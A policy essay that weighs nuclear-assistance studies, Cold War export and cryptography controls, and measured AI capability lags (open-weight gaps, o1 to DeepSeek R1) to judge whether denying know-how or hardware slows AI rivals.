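Here h₀(t) is a baseline risk, each x is a fact about the country, such as its income or whether it has received help, and each b is the weight estimated for that fact from the data. Receiving help multiplies the risk by e^b. Kroenig estimated b for help at 2.093, so help made the risk about eight times as high, a rise of 711%. Among the 18 countries that already had a weapons programme, help made the risk about 4.4 times as high, a rise of 338%.

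Both estimates are very imprecise. Kroenig's standard errors imply 95% ranges of roughly 2 to 28 times for all countries and 1.1 to 17 times for those with programmes. His estimate for domestic industry was larger than either. Countries that made their own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about 31 times the risk of countries that did not.

The main weakness is the small number of successes. The result held when Kroenig removed China, Israel or Pakistan one at a time, but assistance no longer had a statistically significant effect when he removed any two of them. He replies that this is unsurprising, because only one successful recipient then remains. That is fair, but the result still depends on three countries whose histories were already well known, so it adds less to the case histories than a sample of 156 suggests. The full model also uses nine variables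 to explain at most nine acquisitions.

### Civilian help

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, defined assistance much more widely, as the transfer of nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful purposes. He measured it using more than 2,000 civilian agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Help made countries more likely to start a weapons programme and to get the bomb, especially if they faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk. Fuhrmann supported the statistics with short histories of the Indian and Pakistani programmes.

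The likely mechanism is that a country with trained staff and reactors can start a weapons programme more cheaply, so a smaller provocation may be enough to make it try. But a count of agreements is a rough measure of assistance, because it does not record how much each agreement delivered.

But when Kroenig tested whether foreign help with building a reactor made a country more likely to get the bomb, the estimated effect was negative in every version of the model and statistically significant in some. He suggests that the Nonproliferation Treaty may be working as intended, with countries giving up the option of a bomb in return for help with civilian technology.

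*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) compares countries that were building or running nuclear power stations with countries that were not. Those with nuclear power were not significantly more likely to seek a bomb, and among countries with a weapons programme, they were not significantly more likely to succeed. Miller accepts that nuclear power makes a country more capable of building a bomb, but he thinks two political effects offset this. A civilian industry attracts inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, which are then more likely to notice a weapons programme. It also gives the country more to lose from sanctions. Miller's result weakens Fuhrmann's but does not refute it, because with so few nuclear states a real effect could be too small to detect, and because a country can sign many agreements without ever building a power station.

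In *Curbing Nuclear Latency*, Kim (2018) found that the link between civilian nuclear assistance and weapons holds only for the first half of the nuclear era. She attributes the change to controls that supplier states agreed in the mid-1970s, which restricted sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. If she is right, suppliers can sell ordinary nuclear technology fairly safely as long as they can distinguish it from the dangerous technology and withhold the latter.

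### Help that slows a programme down

The political scientist Alexander Montgomery has argued that outside help can hold a programme back. In 2005 he warned that countries receiving help would still struggle without the tacit knowledge that comes from long experience. In his 2013 chapter *Stop Helping Me*, he argued that help may stop a country from developing that knowledge. If foreign technicians install a plant and keep it running, the local staff never make the mistakes they would have learned from.

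Montgomery measured how long countries took to succeed and found that those without assistance finished sooner than those with it. The Strategic Studies Quarterly review of *The Nuclear Renaissance and International Security*, the book that contains his chapter, objects that he counted the Soviet Union, Britain and France as unassisted, although their know-how went back to the wartime Allied project. The objection is strong for the Soviet Union, which had stolen plans, and for Britain, which had veterans of Los Alamos, but weaker for France. By MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates, the Soviet programme took four years and the British five, compared with about nine for China. Counting the Soviet Union and Britain as assisted would therefore remove two of the quickest programmes from the unassisted group.

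Kroenig's list of recipients also leaves out the Soviet Union and Britain. If he had included them, five of his nine nuclear states would count as having had help, instead of three. Counting spies and returning scientists as assistance would therefore weaken Montgomery's finding and probably strengthen Kroenig's.

Comparing only countries that succeeded creates another problem. Suppose help allows a country with little industry to finish in 15 years when it would otherwise have given up. That country raises the average time for the assisted group, so help looks harmful in the case where it mattered most. Montgomery's mechanism is still believable, and it fits Kemp's view that the centrifuge drawings A. Q. Khan stole slowed Pakistan down, but the comparison of finishing times is poor evidence for it.

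### Why recipients differ from other countries

Countries that want a bomb seek nuclear help, so recipients would get the bomb more often than other countries even if the help were useless. Researchers call this selection. Kroenig's comparison among countries with weapons programmes removes some of it, which may be why the estimate falls from eight times to 4.4 times. But the data do not distinguish between a programme that is a national priority and one that consists of a few scientists keeping an option open.

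Suppliers also choose whom to help, and Kroenig found in *Exporting the Bomb* that their strategic interests most influenced who received sensitive help. They were more willing to help a country that shared an enemy with them, and such a country has its own reason to want a bomb. *Supply to Deny*, a 2020 article by Rebecca Davis Gibbons, argues that studies linking help to proliferation draw attention away from the use of nuclear supply to prevent it. If suppliers offer reactors to countries that agree to give up weapons, civilian help will look safer than it would be without that bargain.

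A supplier may even help a country that it suspects of wanting a bomb. *Scientific intelligence, nuclear assistance, and bargaining* sets out a mathematical model in which help shortens the time to a bomb but also reveals how competent the recipient's scientists are. The supplier sometimes accepts the faster progress because this knowledge helps it judge what else to offer in negotiations.

Kroenig tried to deal with selection by matching observations of countries that had received help with the most similar observations of countries that had not, based on income, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade. In the matched sample, help made the risk about 13 times as high, and he concluded that his first estimate was, if anything, too low. But matching can only balance what a researcher has measured, and he had no measure of how badly a government wanted the bomb or how good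 its engineers were.

### Why the studies cannot separate know-how from equipment

Even if the selection problem were fully solved, it would still be hard to choose between denying know-how and denying hardware, because Kroenig's variable combines designs, materials and plants, and recipients usually got several of these at once. The invented figures below show why that matters. Each of the last three columns gives the share of countries that would get the bomb under a different explanation.

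| What a country received | Countries in the data | If know-how matters | If equipment matters | If a country needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Know-how only | 0 | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Equipment only | 0 | 5% | 25% | 5% |
| Both | 20 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A researcher with these data sees only the first and last rows, where all three explanations predict the same rise in the share, from 5% without help to 25% with it. No statistical method can show which part of the help was responsible. Yet the explanations imply different policies: under the first, a government needs to guard only know-how; under the second, only equipment; and under the third, withholding either one is enough.

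Kroenig's real data have almost the same gap, because no country got only a bomb design. All twelve recipients got help with reprocessing, enrichment or both, and Israel, Pakistan and Libya also got a design. Two of those three had the bomb by 2000, compared with one of the other nine. The designs may not explain this difference, because Israel also got a large reactor from France and Pakistan got highly enriched uranium from China. Help with a plant can itself combine machines, drawings and engineers who stay to run it.

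A yes-or-no variable also doesn't show how much help a country received. Kroenig's table lists Egypt as a recipient of French reprocessing help from 1980, but his case histories cite Egypt as a country that failed to find a supplier. He presumably means that the French help was too small to make much difference, yet it counts the same in the statistics as the help France gave Israel.

### What the studies support about hands-on help

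All three successful recipients got help from skilled people as well as equipment. France trained Israeli scientists and let Israeli observers attend its nuclear tests. The Soviet Union trained Chinese technicians. Chinese technicians stayed at a Pakistani enrichment plant until it was fully working. Kroenig's results therefore give moderate support to the claim that sustained help from an experienced state, including both equipment and people, makes a determined country more likely to get the bomb. They do not show that the hands-on help made the difference. The evidence for that comes mainly from histories of bomb-building, in which countries with only documents had great difficulty.

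Montgomery and Kroenig may both be right if teaching local staff speeds up a programme and doing the work for them slows it down, but neither measured that difference. The studies also measure what happened when suppliers gave help, which is not quite the same as what a government gains by refusing it, because a country refused help may find another supplier or solve the problem alone.

Some of the variables have a reasonable counterpart in AI, and others have none.

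| Variable in the nuclear studies | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Bomb design | Unpublished algorithmic insights and the code that uses them |
| Weapons-grade material | None that is close, because people can copy model weights |
| Help building an enrichment or reprocessing plant | Help building a data centre or chip factory, including engineers who install the machines |
| Civilian nuclear agreements | University training, joint research, and sales of chips or cloud computing |
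| Domestic industry | A country's own chipmaking and electricity supply |
| Starting a weapons programme | None for China, which is already developing advanced AI |
| Getting the bomb | Reaching a fixed threshold, such as a particular dangerous capability. There is none for a moving lead |

The comparison is most useful for chip plants, where it suggests that a government withholding chipmaking machines also has reason to withhold the engineers who install them. For AI models, the equivalent of hands-on help is an experienced researcher joining a rival's laboratory.

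The studies of civilian nuclear assistance apply poorly to AI. Fuhrmann and Miller asked whether a peaceful nuclear industry leads to a separate weapons programme, but a bank and an army can use the same AI model. The suppliers Kim studied could restrict enrichment and reprocessing while still selling reactors. A similar dividing line is harder to find for general-purpose chips, although governments had already spent decades trying to draw one for computers and machine tools.

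## The record of Cold War controls on commercial technology and cryptography

Most of that effort went through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which from 1949 to 1994 limited what Western firms could sell to the Soviet bloc. American officials also tried to limit what universities published, and what anyone published or sold in cryptography, the science of codes. These controls are closer precedents for AI than controls on nuclear weapons are, because much of the know-how about computers, machine tools and codes belonged to companies and universities that wanted to sell or publish it.

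### How CoCom worked

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes CoCom as a "gentlemen's agreement" that never became a treaty. Its members, seventeen by the end, were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. The informality suited governments that did not want to advertise their discrimination against Soviet trade. Delegates met in Paris to agree what to restrict, and each government then applied the lists under its own laws.

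According to the CIA, the controls had separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. Members seldom disagreed about weapons and reactors, but they argued over the industrial list because it covered dual-use goods such as computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machines, which have both civilian and military uses.

Disagreement over a few products could delay a whole control list. In the talks on the 1959 list, the allies wanted to export three kinds of electronic equipment and notify CoCom afterwards. The United States thought this would leave little real control and wanted consultation before each sale, but the allies expected Washington to object to most requests. The members could not agree and postponed the new list by a month, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks.

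Governments could also ask for exceptions by arguing that an item no longer mattered militarily or would probably stay in civilian hands. During the détente of the 1970s, they made thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped make Soviet missiles more accurate. As Washington asked for more exceptions, its allies did too.

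### How the Soviet Union got round the controls

The Congressional Research Service (1982) described a national-level Soviet programme to acquire Western technology, approved at the top of the Communist Party. Lind and Mastanduno report that by the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers worldwide were trying to steal technology, including some sixty at the consulate near Silicon Valley. They placed agents in Western firms, bribed customs officials and set up dummy companies. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology that the Soviet Union had. That figure does not measure how often the controls failed, because it includes material collected openly and leaves out whatever the Soviet services wanted but failed to get.

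Some firms sold willingly, and each breach gave other sellers a reason to stop complying. Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied computer-controlled milling machines to a Leningrad shipyard, which used them to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had earlier refused, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar machines. France defended its own sale partly by saying that CoCom "did not work very well".

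### What CoCom delayed

Nobody has measured how long CoCom held the Soviet Union back, but there are several estimates. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Defense Department's export controls, wrote in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later estimated from internal KGB documents that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. In 1987 a National Academy of Sciences committee put the West's general lead at five to ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*.

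These numbers mostly describe how far behind the Soviet Union was, not how much of the gap the controls caused. The two Defense Department estimates for the 1970s also differ by a factor of at least two. The committee also cited the department's calculation that the Soviet military would save $500 million to $1 billion a year if it could get the technology that controls denied it. This suggests that the controls imposed a real cost on the Soviet Union, though the estimate comes from their main advocate.

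Lind and Mastanduno accept that the controls probably slowed the Soviet Union, and cite the economist Philip Hanson's similar judgement. But they think the Soviet economy itself may have held the country back more. Soviet managers had to meet production quotas, and installing an unfamiliar process put those quotas at risk. At one chemical plant, managers made their British suppliers rewrite "open valve A" as "open valve A using both hands, three times counterclockwise". The historian Chris Miller argues that copying Western chips kept the Soviet Union behind. By the time Soviet engineers could reproduce a plant, the West had moved on, so theft did little to close the gap.

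This makes CoCom hard to use as evidence for or against controls. If a rival gets equipment and still falls behind, the equipment was not enough, but that doesn't show what the rival would have done with unlimited supplies.

### Why such controls are harder now

As in the Cold War, the United States and a few allies make most of the advanced technology they want to withhold. Lind and Mastanduno argue that other conditions are less favourable to controls now. CoCom's members all feared the Soviet Union and belonged to military alliances against it, whereas the Netherlands and Germany face no direct military threat from China. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most 10% of CoCom members' trade, but China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and can retaliate by withholding critical minerals. CoCom announced its restrictions for all members at once. Washington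 now negotiates with governments separately, which has given Chinese firms time to stockpile before each new restriction takes full effect.

The United States and its CoCom allies disagreed when it wanted stricter controls than they did. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States extended its sanctions to foreign companies that used American technology. This threatened a gas pipeline that European firms were helping to build in the Soviet Union, and European governments told their firms to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts.

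Lind and Mastanduno's most important point for AI is that Chinese firms absorb foreign technology far better than Soviet ones did. They also suggest that American controls, including today's chip rules, may be speeding up Chinese innovation. The evidence for this is weaker, because although Chinese firms have made impressive products under the controls, they might have made better ones without them.

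### The Bucy report's case for guarding know-how

In the mid-1970s the Defense Department asked a task force of officials and industry executives whether American export controls covered the right things. The task force's report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), became known as the Bucy report after the task force's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments. Four groups studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and all concluded that controlling design and manufacturing know-how mattered most.

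They reasoned that a country that buys a product gets the use of it, while one that learns to make the product can make more, improve it and apply the skill elsewhere. A government can refuse the next shipment of a product, but it cannot take back what it has taught. They also thought that taking products apart rarely showed how to make them. The task force therefore wanted to remove most finished products from the lists and concentrate on three kinds of export:

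- detailed instructions for design and manufacture;
- "keystone" equipment, meaning the one special machine that completes a production line;
- products that came with extensive training in how to operate or maintain them.

The task force ranked 17 ways of passing on technology by how much the supplier takes part. Building a complete factory for the buyer came first, followed by licences with extensive teaching and by joint ventures. Product sales, brochures and trade exhibits came near the bottom. Engineering documents ranked fairly high, in contrast to the experience of the bomb programmes, probably because the task force assumed a recipient with competent engineers, adequate suppliers and a clear goal. It believed that the Soviet Union met those conditions, but Lind and Mastanduno's account suggests that it overestimated the Soviet Union. China's leading AI companies do seem to meet those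 conditions.

The report also distinguished gradual improvements from jumps. When two countries are improving the same process, the one behind will partly catch up despite any controls, so withholding an improvement gains only the time the other needs to reach it alone. A jump is worth guarding more closely, because few people understand it at first and a rival may take years to find it. Controls therefore work best on technologies that are changing quickly. AI is changing quickly, but its best-known jump, the transformer, was public from the start because Google's researchers published it in 2017.

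The task force relied on the judgement of its members, who called their own ranking arbitrary. Many also worked for companies that would gain from freer sales of finished products. A Phenomenal World review of Mario Daniels and John Krige's history of export controls adds that the Defense Department wanted more say over exports after losing money and influence in the Vietnam years. But the executives acknowledged that in three of their four industries, some companies had sold know-how that competitors considered secret, often because they needed cash or wanted access to a closed market.

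Applied to AI, the reasoning in the task force's report supports denying rivals more hardware than its main conclusion suggests. The task force wanted officials to judge a product by what it lets the buyer do. Buying an advanced AI chip does not give the buyer the know-how to make chips, but it does let the buyer train models, so the chip could stay on a short list of controlled products. A machine that prints the finest patterns on chips is a good example of keystone equipment.

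Congress wrote the report's categories into the Export Administration Act of 1979 and told the Defense Department to list the critical technologies. The resulting Militarily Critical Technologies List ran to about 700 pages by 1982, and part of it was classified, so some exporters could not see what it covered. *Defense Technologies* (2006), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that export officials did not use the list because it was too broad and out of date. Nine of its 20 sections had not been updated in ten years. GAO's *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013) reported that the department had cut the programme's funding in 2011 and stopped updating the list.

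Officials also widened controls on know-how while keeping most of their controls on products. Lind and Mastanduno note that after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington pressed its allies to restrict even common personal computers. This was nearly the opposite of the trade Bucy had proposed. Know-how is much harder to list than machines, because the same skill serves civilian and military work and the important details keep changing. A government trying to list algorithmic insights worth guarding would have the same trouble, and would probably need to update the list every few months.

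### The dispute over university research

The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) found that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities and open science. Universities had seemed an obvious place for know-how to leak, and some Soviet exchange visitors did have intelligence assignments. By 1982 officials were considering export controls on scientific communication and a right to review some research before publication. A panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, wrote the report, and the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation paid for it.

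The panel thought that restrictions would also slow American research, and preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy. It recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all of these conditions:

- it was developing rapidly and could move quickly from basic science to use;
- it had direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production techniques;
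- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit soon;
- the United States was the only source, or every other source was a friendly country with equally secure controls.

Even then, the panel wanted only mild limits on work that did not merit classification. The government could bar citizens of named countries from a project it funded and have 60 days to ask for changes to a paper, but the university would keep the right to publish.

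The panel's reassurance depended on most university research being far from a usable product. It named large-scale chip design as a possible exception, because campus work in that field led directly to manufacturing methods. It worried more about the know-how a visitor gained from long participation in a project than about published papers. Much AI research resembles chip design in this respect, since a developer can use a new training method within weeks. But AI often fails the panel's last condition, because Chinese researchers publish strong work of their own, which American secrecy would not stop.

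President Reagan settled most of the dispute with directive NSDD-189, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It left "fundamental research", meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required controls on such research when it was federally funded, officials were to classify it, and to make that decision before awarding the grant. They could not otherwise restrict unclassified work unless a statute allowed it.

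Scientists had fought hard for this policy. The American Institute of Physics welcomed it in an editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, which traced the dispute to the Bucy report. The policy outlasted the Cold War. As national security adviser, Rice (2001) confirmed in *Condoleezza Rice Letter on NSDD 189* that it would stay in force while the government reviewed its export controls.

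NSDD-189's definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research, so the directive doesn't cover the many valuable results that frontier AI companies keep secret. Universities can rely on it for their published work, but it is not a reason to leave a company's secret training methods unprotected.

### Cryptography from the 1970s to 2000

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which showed how strangers could agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap.

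The two people openly choose a prime number p and another number g. One picks a secret number a and sends the remainder left when gᵃ is divided by p. The other picks a secret number b and sends the remainder for gᵇ. Each then raises the number received to the power of their own secret and takes the remainder again, and both get the same result:

(gᵇ)ᵃ mod p = (gᵃ)ᵇ mod p

With p = 23, g = 5, a = 6 and b = 15, the two parties send each other 8 and 19, and both compute the key, 2. An eavesdropper who sees 23, 5, 8 and 19 can easily work out the key because the numbers are so small, but nobody knew a practical way to do it when p had hundreds of digits. The method is short enough to write on a postcard, and an ordinary computer can carry it out.

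American arms-export rules covered technical information as well as weapons. The National Academies quote a passage that included "any technology that advances the state of the art" in a militarily significant area. In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, warned an engineers' association that papers at an international conference might break these rules. Hellman presented his group's work anyway. The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew it after protests.

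The NSA then turned to persuasion, and by 1982 researchers had voluntarily agreed to let it read papers on cryptography and negotiate changes before publication. The Corson panel thought this arrangement depended on the unusual situation in cryptography and was unlikely to work in most other fields.

Secrecy had worked better in Britain, but it gained little time. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, had found the same kinds of method between 1970 and 1974, and the agency kept them secret until 1997. Outsiders discovered them independently within about four years. GCHQ lost its lead without any leak from its staff, because other people were working on the same problem. A company guarding an algorithmic insight faces the same risk whenever several strong laboratories are seeking the same improvement.

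In the 1990s the dispute shifted from research papers to products. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export to keep foreign adversaries from using it to hide their communications. Companies could export ordinary software fairly easily only if it used weak keys, typically of 40 bits. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one by trial in about eight days, mostly on ordinary workstations. A 128-bit key takes the user's computer hardly any extra work, but it has 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as many possible values and would have defeated any such search.

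Strong encryption software spread beyond the United States despite export controls. In 1991 an American programmer, Phil Zimmermann, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years but brought no charges. PGP's supporters later printed its code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to rebuild the program.

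American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and a programmer challenged the export rules in court as a limit on free speech. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most retail encryption of any strength after a single review, and let programmers publish source code online if they notified officials. The government kept some licensing rules but stopped trying to keep strong encryption from foreigners.

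Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the controls failed. They are right if the aim was to deny strong encryption to a capable foreign government or a determined individual. But the controls probably delayed its everyday use abroad, because many people there used the weakened version that came with their software.

### Public ideas and ordinary computers

The controls on encryption failed because foreigners could learn the methods from public sources and run them on ordinary computers, with no need for scarce equipment. Either condition could have held without the other, and a government's options differ depending on which one holds.

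| | Ordinary computers are enough | The work needs scarce equipment |
|---|---|---|
| **The idea is public** | Encryption after 1976. A government has little left to withhold | Published methods for training the largest AI models. Hardware denial can still work |
| **The idea is secret** | GCHQ's methods before 1976. Secrecy works until somebody leaks or rediscovers the idea | Unpublished methods for training the largest AI models. Both kinds of denial can work |

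AI partly shares the problem of public ideas, since export rules cannot contain methods that researchers have already published. Frontier companies now publish less about their newest methods, so there are still secrets to protect, though perhaps not for long.

Encryption controls were also weak because one person with a laptop could get the full benefit of encryption. This weakness mostly does not apply to AI, since a developer who has read every relevant paper still needs thousands of advanced chips to train a frontier model. The failure of encryption controls is therefore a poor argument against controlling chips. CoCom is a better guide to chip controls, and its main problems were smuggling, exceptions and allies who wanted the trade.

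Once a company releases a small open-weight model that runs on a home computer, however, officials have no more chance of recalling it than they had of recalling the encryption program PGP. As algorithms and chips improve, the same capability also needs less equipment, so more of what once took a data centre will become hard to control, as encryption is.

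## Measurements of how fast AI ideas spread

Outsiders took about four years to rediscover GCHQ's secret encryption methods. Sceptics of know-how denial say that AI ideas get out within months. Researchers have measured several delays of about that length, but a gap between two companies' scores doesn't measure how long an idea takes to spread from one to the other.

| Delay | Newest figure | Evidence |
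|---|---|---|
| From discovery to publication | About 10 months for OpenAI's o1, the best-known case | Dates that became public later |
| From a product's release to a rival's match | Under two months, in autumn 2026 | Scores on a capability index |
| From the best closed model to the best open-weight one | 93 days, on 3 December 2026 | Scores on a capability index |
| From an insider's knowledge to the public's | About two and a half months, in May 2026 | One researcher's informed judgement |

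A closed model is one that people can use only through services its developer controls. Secrecy directly affects how long a company holds an idea before publishing it, and how much its staff know that outsiders don't. The two delays between models' scores are weaker evidence of how fast ideas spread, because a rival can match the leader's score without learning how the leader achieved it.

### From discovery to publication

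Outsiders seldom learn when a company made a discovery, so nobody regularly measures the delay between discovery and release. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a May 2026 essay by Buck from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a few cases. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, grew out of a project called Q* that existed by November 2023, ten months before o1's release. OpenAI had earlier released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing the main part of its training.

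The ten-month figure for o1 is a minimum, because OpenAI released the model without publishing how to train it. These are also cases that people remember, and smaller improvements may become known sooner or not at all.

Rivals can also have an idea before it is published. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which show how to divide compute between a bigger model and more training data, before Google DeepMind published them in 2022. They may have found the laws themselves or heard about them.

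Buck thinks competition now pushes companies to release models soon after training. Anthropic published test results for Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, a month after its staff began using it. But AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that a company whose model speeds up its own research has good reason not to share it. In November 2026, Parekh relayed an Axios report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their most capable internal models were safe to release, and that both companies were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. If they do, the delay before release will grow.

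### From a release to a rival's match

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the index (Mantell and Stewart 2026). Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 less than eight weeks earlier, at the start of September. But training a large model takes months, so Google had almost certainly started on Argon before it could study Fable 5.1. The tie probably reflects two well-funded companies working in parallel.

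Epoch AI found that American companies had made every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed them by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

Researchers have also timed how quickly a few individual capabilities spread. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI could build complete cyberattack tools by itself. Anthropic, where they work, had announced the first model with that ability five months earlier. Even a short lead can be useful if its holder has a plan for it. During those months, Anthropic gave selected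 defenders access to its model, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

### From closed models to open-weight ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest measurement of the open-weight lag. It counts the time between the day a publicly available closed model first equalled or beat an open-weight model's score and the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis uses to put old and new models on a common scale.

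By this method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the Chinese company Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. The lag grows by a day every day and falls when a strong open-weight model appears, so the result depends partly on the date of measurement. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

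Kimi scored 337 on the index, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The 93 days measure how old Kimi's level of performance was. No open-weight model had reached 368, so nobody yet knows how long the current gap will last. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which his count leaves out.

Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several that the group has made since 2025, including one by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British government's AI Security Institute made its own comparison in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

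| Source | Date | What it compared | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General capability | 93 days |

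AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February. AISI also ran simulated attacks on computer networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in these simulations as a closed model from November 2025. AISI gives the simulations less weight because it had few of them, but they test whether a model can complete a long task, which the short tasks do not. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for most of 2025, so the gap in cyber skills had narrowed.

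The choice of tests can change the measured lag by months. Raschka puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind the frontier at its release in July 2024, counting from the day OpenAI announced GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis, using different tests, found that open-weight models did not match GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 came out that December, about seven months after the announcement.

Scores for individual models are also uncertain. Epoch AI scores Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, at 151.6, with a range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the central scores of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6. Some of the error probably affects all the models alike, so the lag is less uncertain than the range suggests. Even so, a difference of a few weeks between two estimates of the lag means little.

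### What insiders know before the public

Buck used a thought experiment to estimate the insider's advantage. He compared a job at a frontier company, which would give him access to private information, with a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise know some months later. He estimated that the two would be equally useful to him if the crystal ball showed 2.5 months ahead.

This is an informed judgement by someone who constantly talks to company researchers and sometimes hears what seem to be leaks of important secrets. It is close to the median view of the company staff he asked. He says he isn't very sure of it and would like to see a proper survey done. An outsider with fewer contacts would be further behind.

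The number is also not an estimate of how fast algorithmic insights spread, because Buck was asking what would help him make AI safer. He thinks the most valuable private information for that is how companies train models to behave well. He ranks algorithms and model design last, partly because few such secrets affect safety. A rival developer would rank them much higher, and might find a year-old training method more useful than all the other private information.

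Buck thinks companies have few important technical secrets partly because open-weight models are not far behind. His estimate and the open-weight lag are therefore not independent evidence. He adds that open-weight developers probably relied heavily on distillation, so their algorithms may be further behind than their scores suggest.

### From OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek's R1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and a paper on its method, on 20 January 2025. Raschka's figure for R1 is 130 days, the time between the two releases.

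OpenAI's announcement contained some useful facts. OpenAI said it had taught o1 to reason in writing through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the successful ones more likely. The announcement included charts showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think, along with a few examples of the model's reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the training algorithm, the data or the rule for rewarding an answer. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, which made distillation harder.

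DeepSeek therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what it was. It had to find a reward and a training procedure that produced the same result. It already had a suitable algorithm, called GRPO, which it had published in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then compares that reward with the rest of the group:

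Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage (A) of about 1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training then makes the steps in the right answer more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. Developers had often used a second large model to judge how well an attempt was going, but GRPO does not require training one.

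DeepSeek's paper reports that the company tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps. Many outsiders had guessed that OpenAI was using these two methods, but neither worked well enough for DeepSeek. It succeeded with a simpler method, which was to reward a correct final answer in the right format. An early version trained this way, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% on a hard American mathematics competition. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand worked examples. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, level with the full version of o1.

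How long DeepSeek took depends on the starting point. It released R1 46 days after OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December 2024, 130 days after the o1 preview, and about 14 months after the first reports of Q*. The 130-day figure best measures how long a rival needs once it has seen a new approach work, but even that overstates the time, because DeepSeek showed a preview of its own after 69 days.

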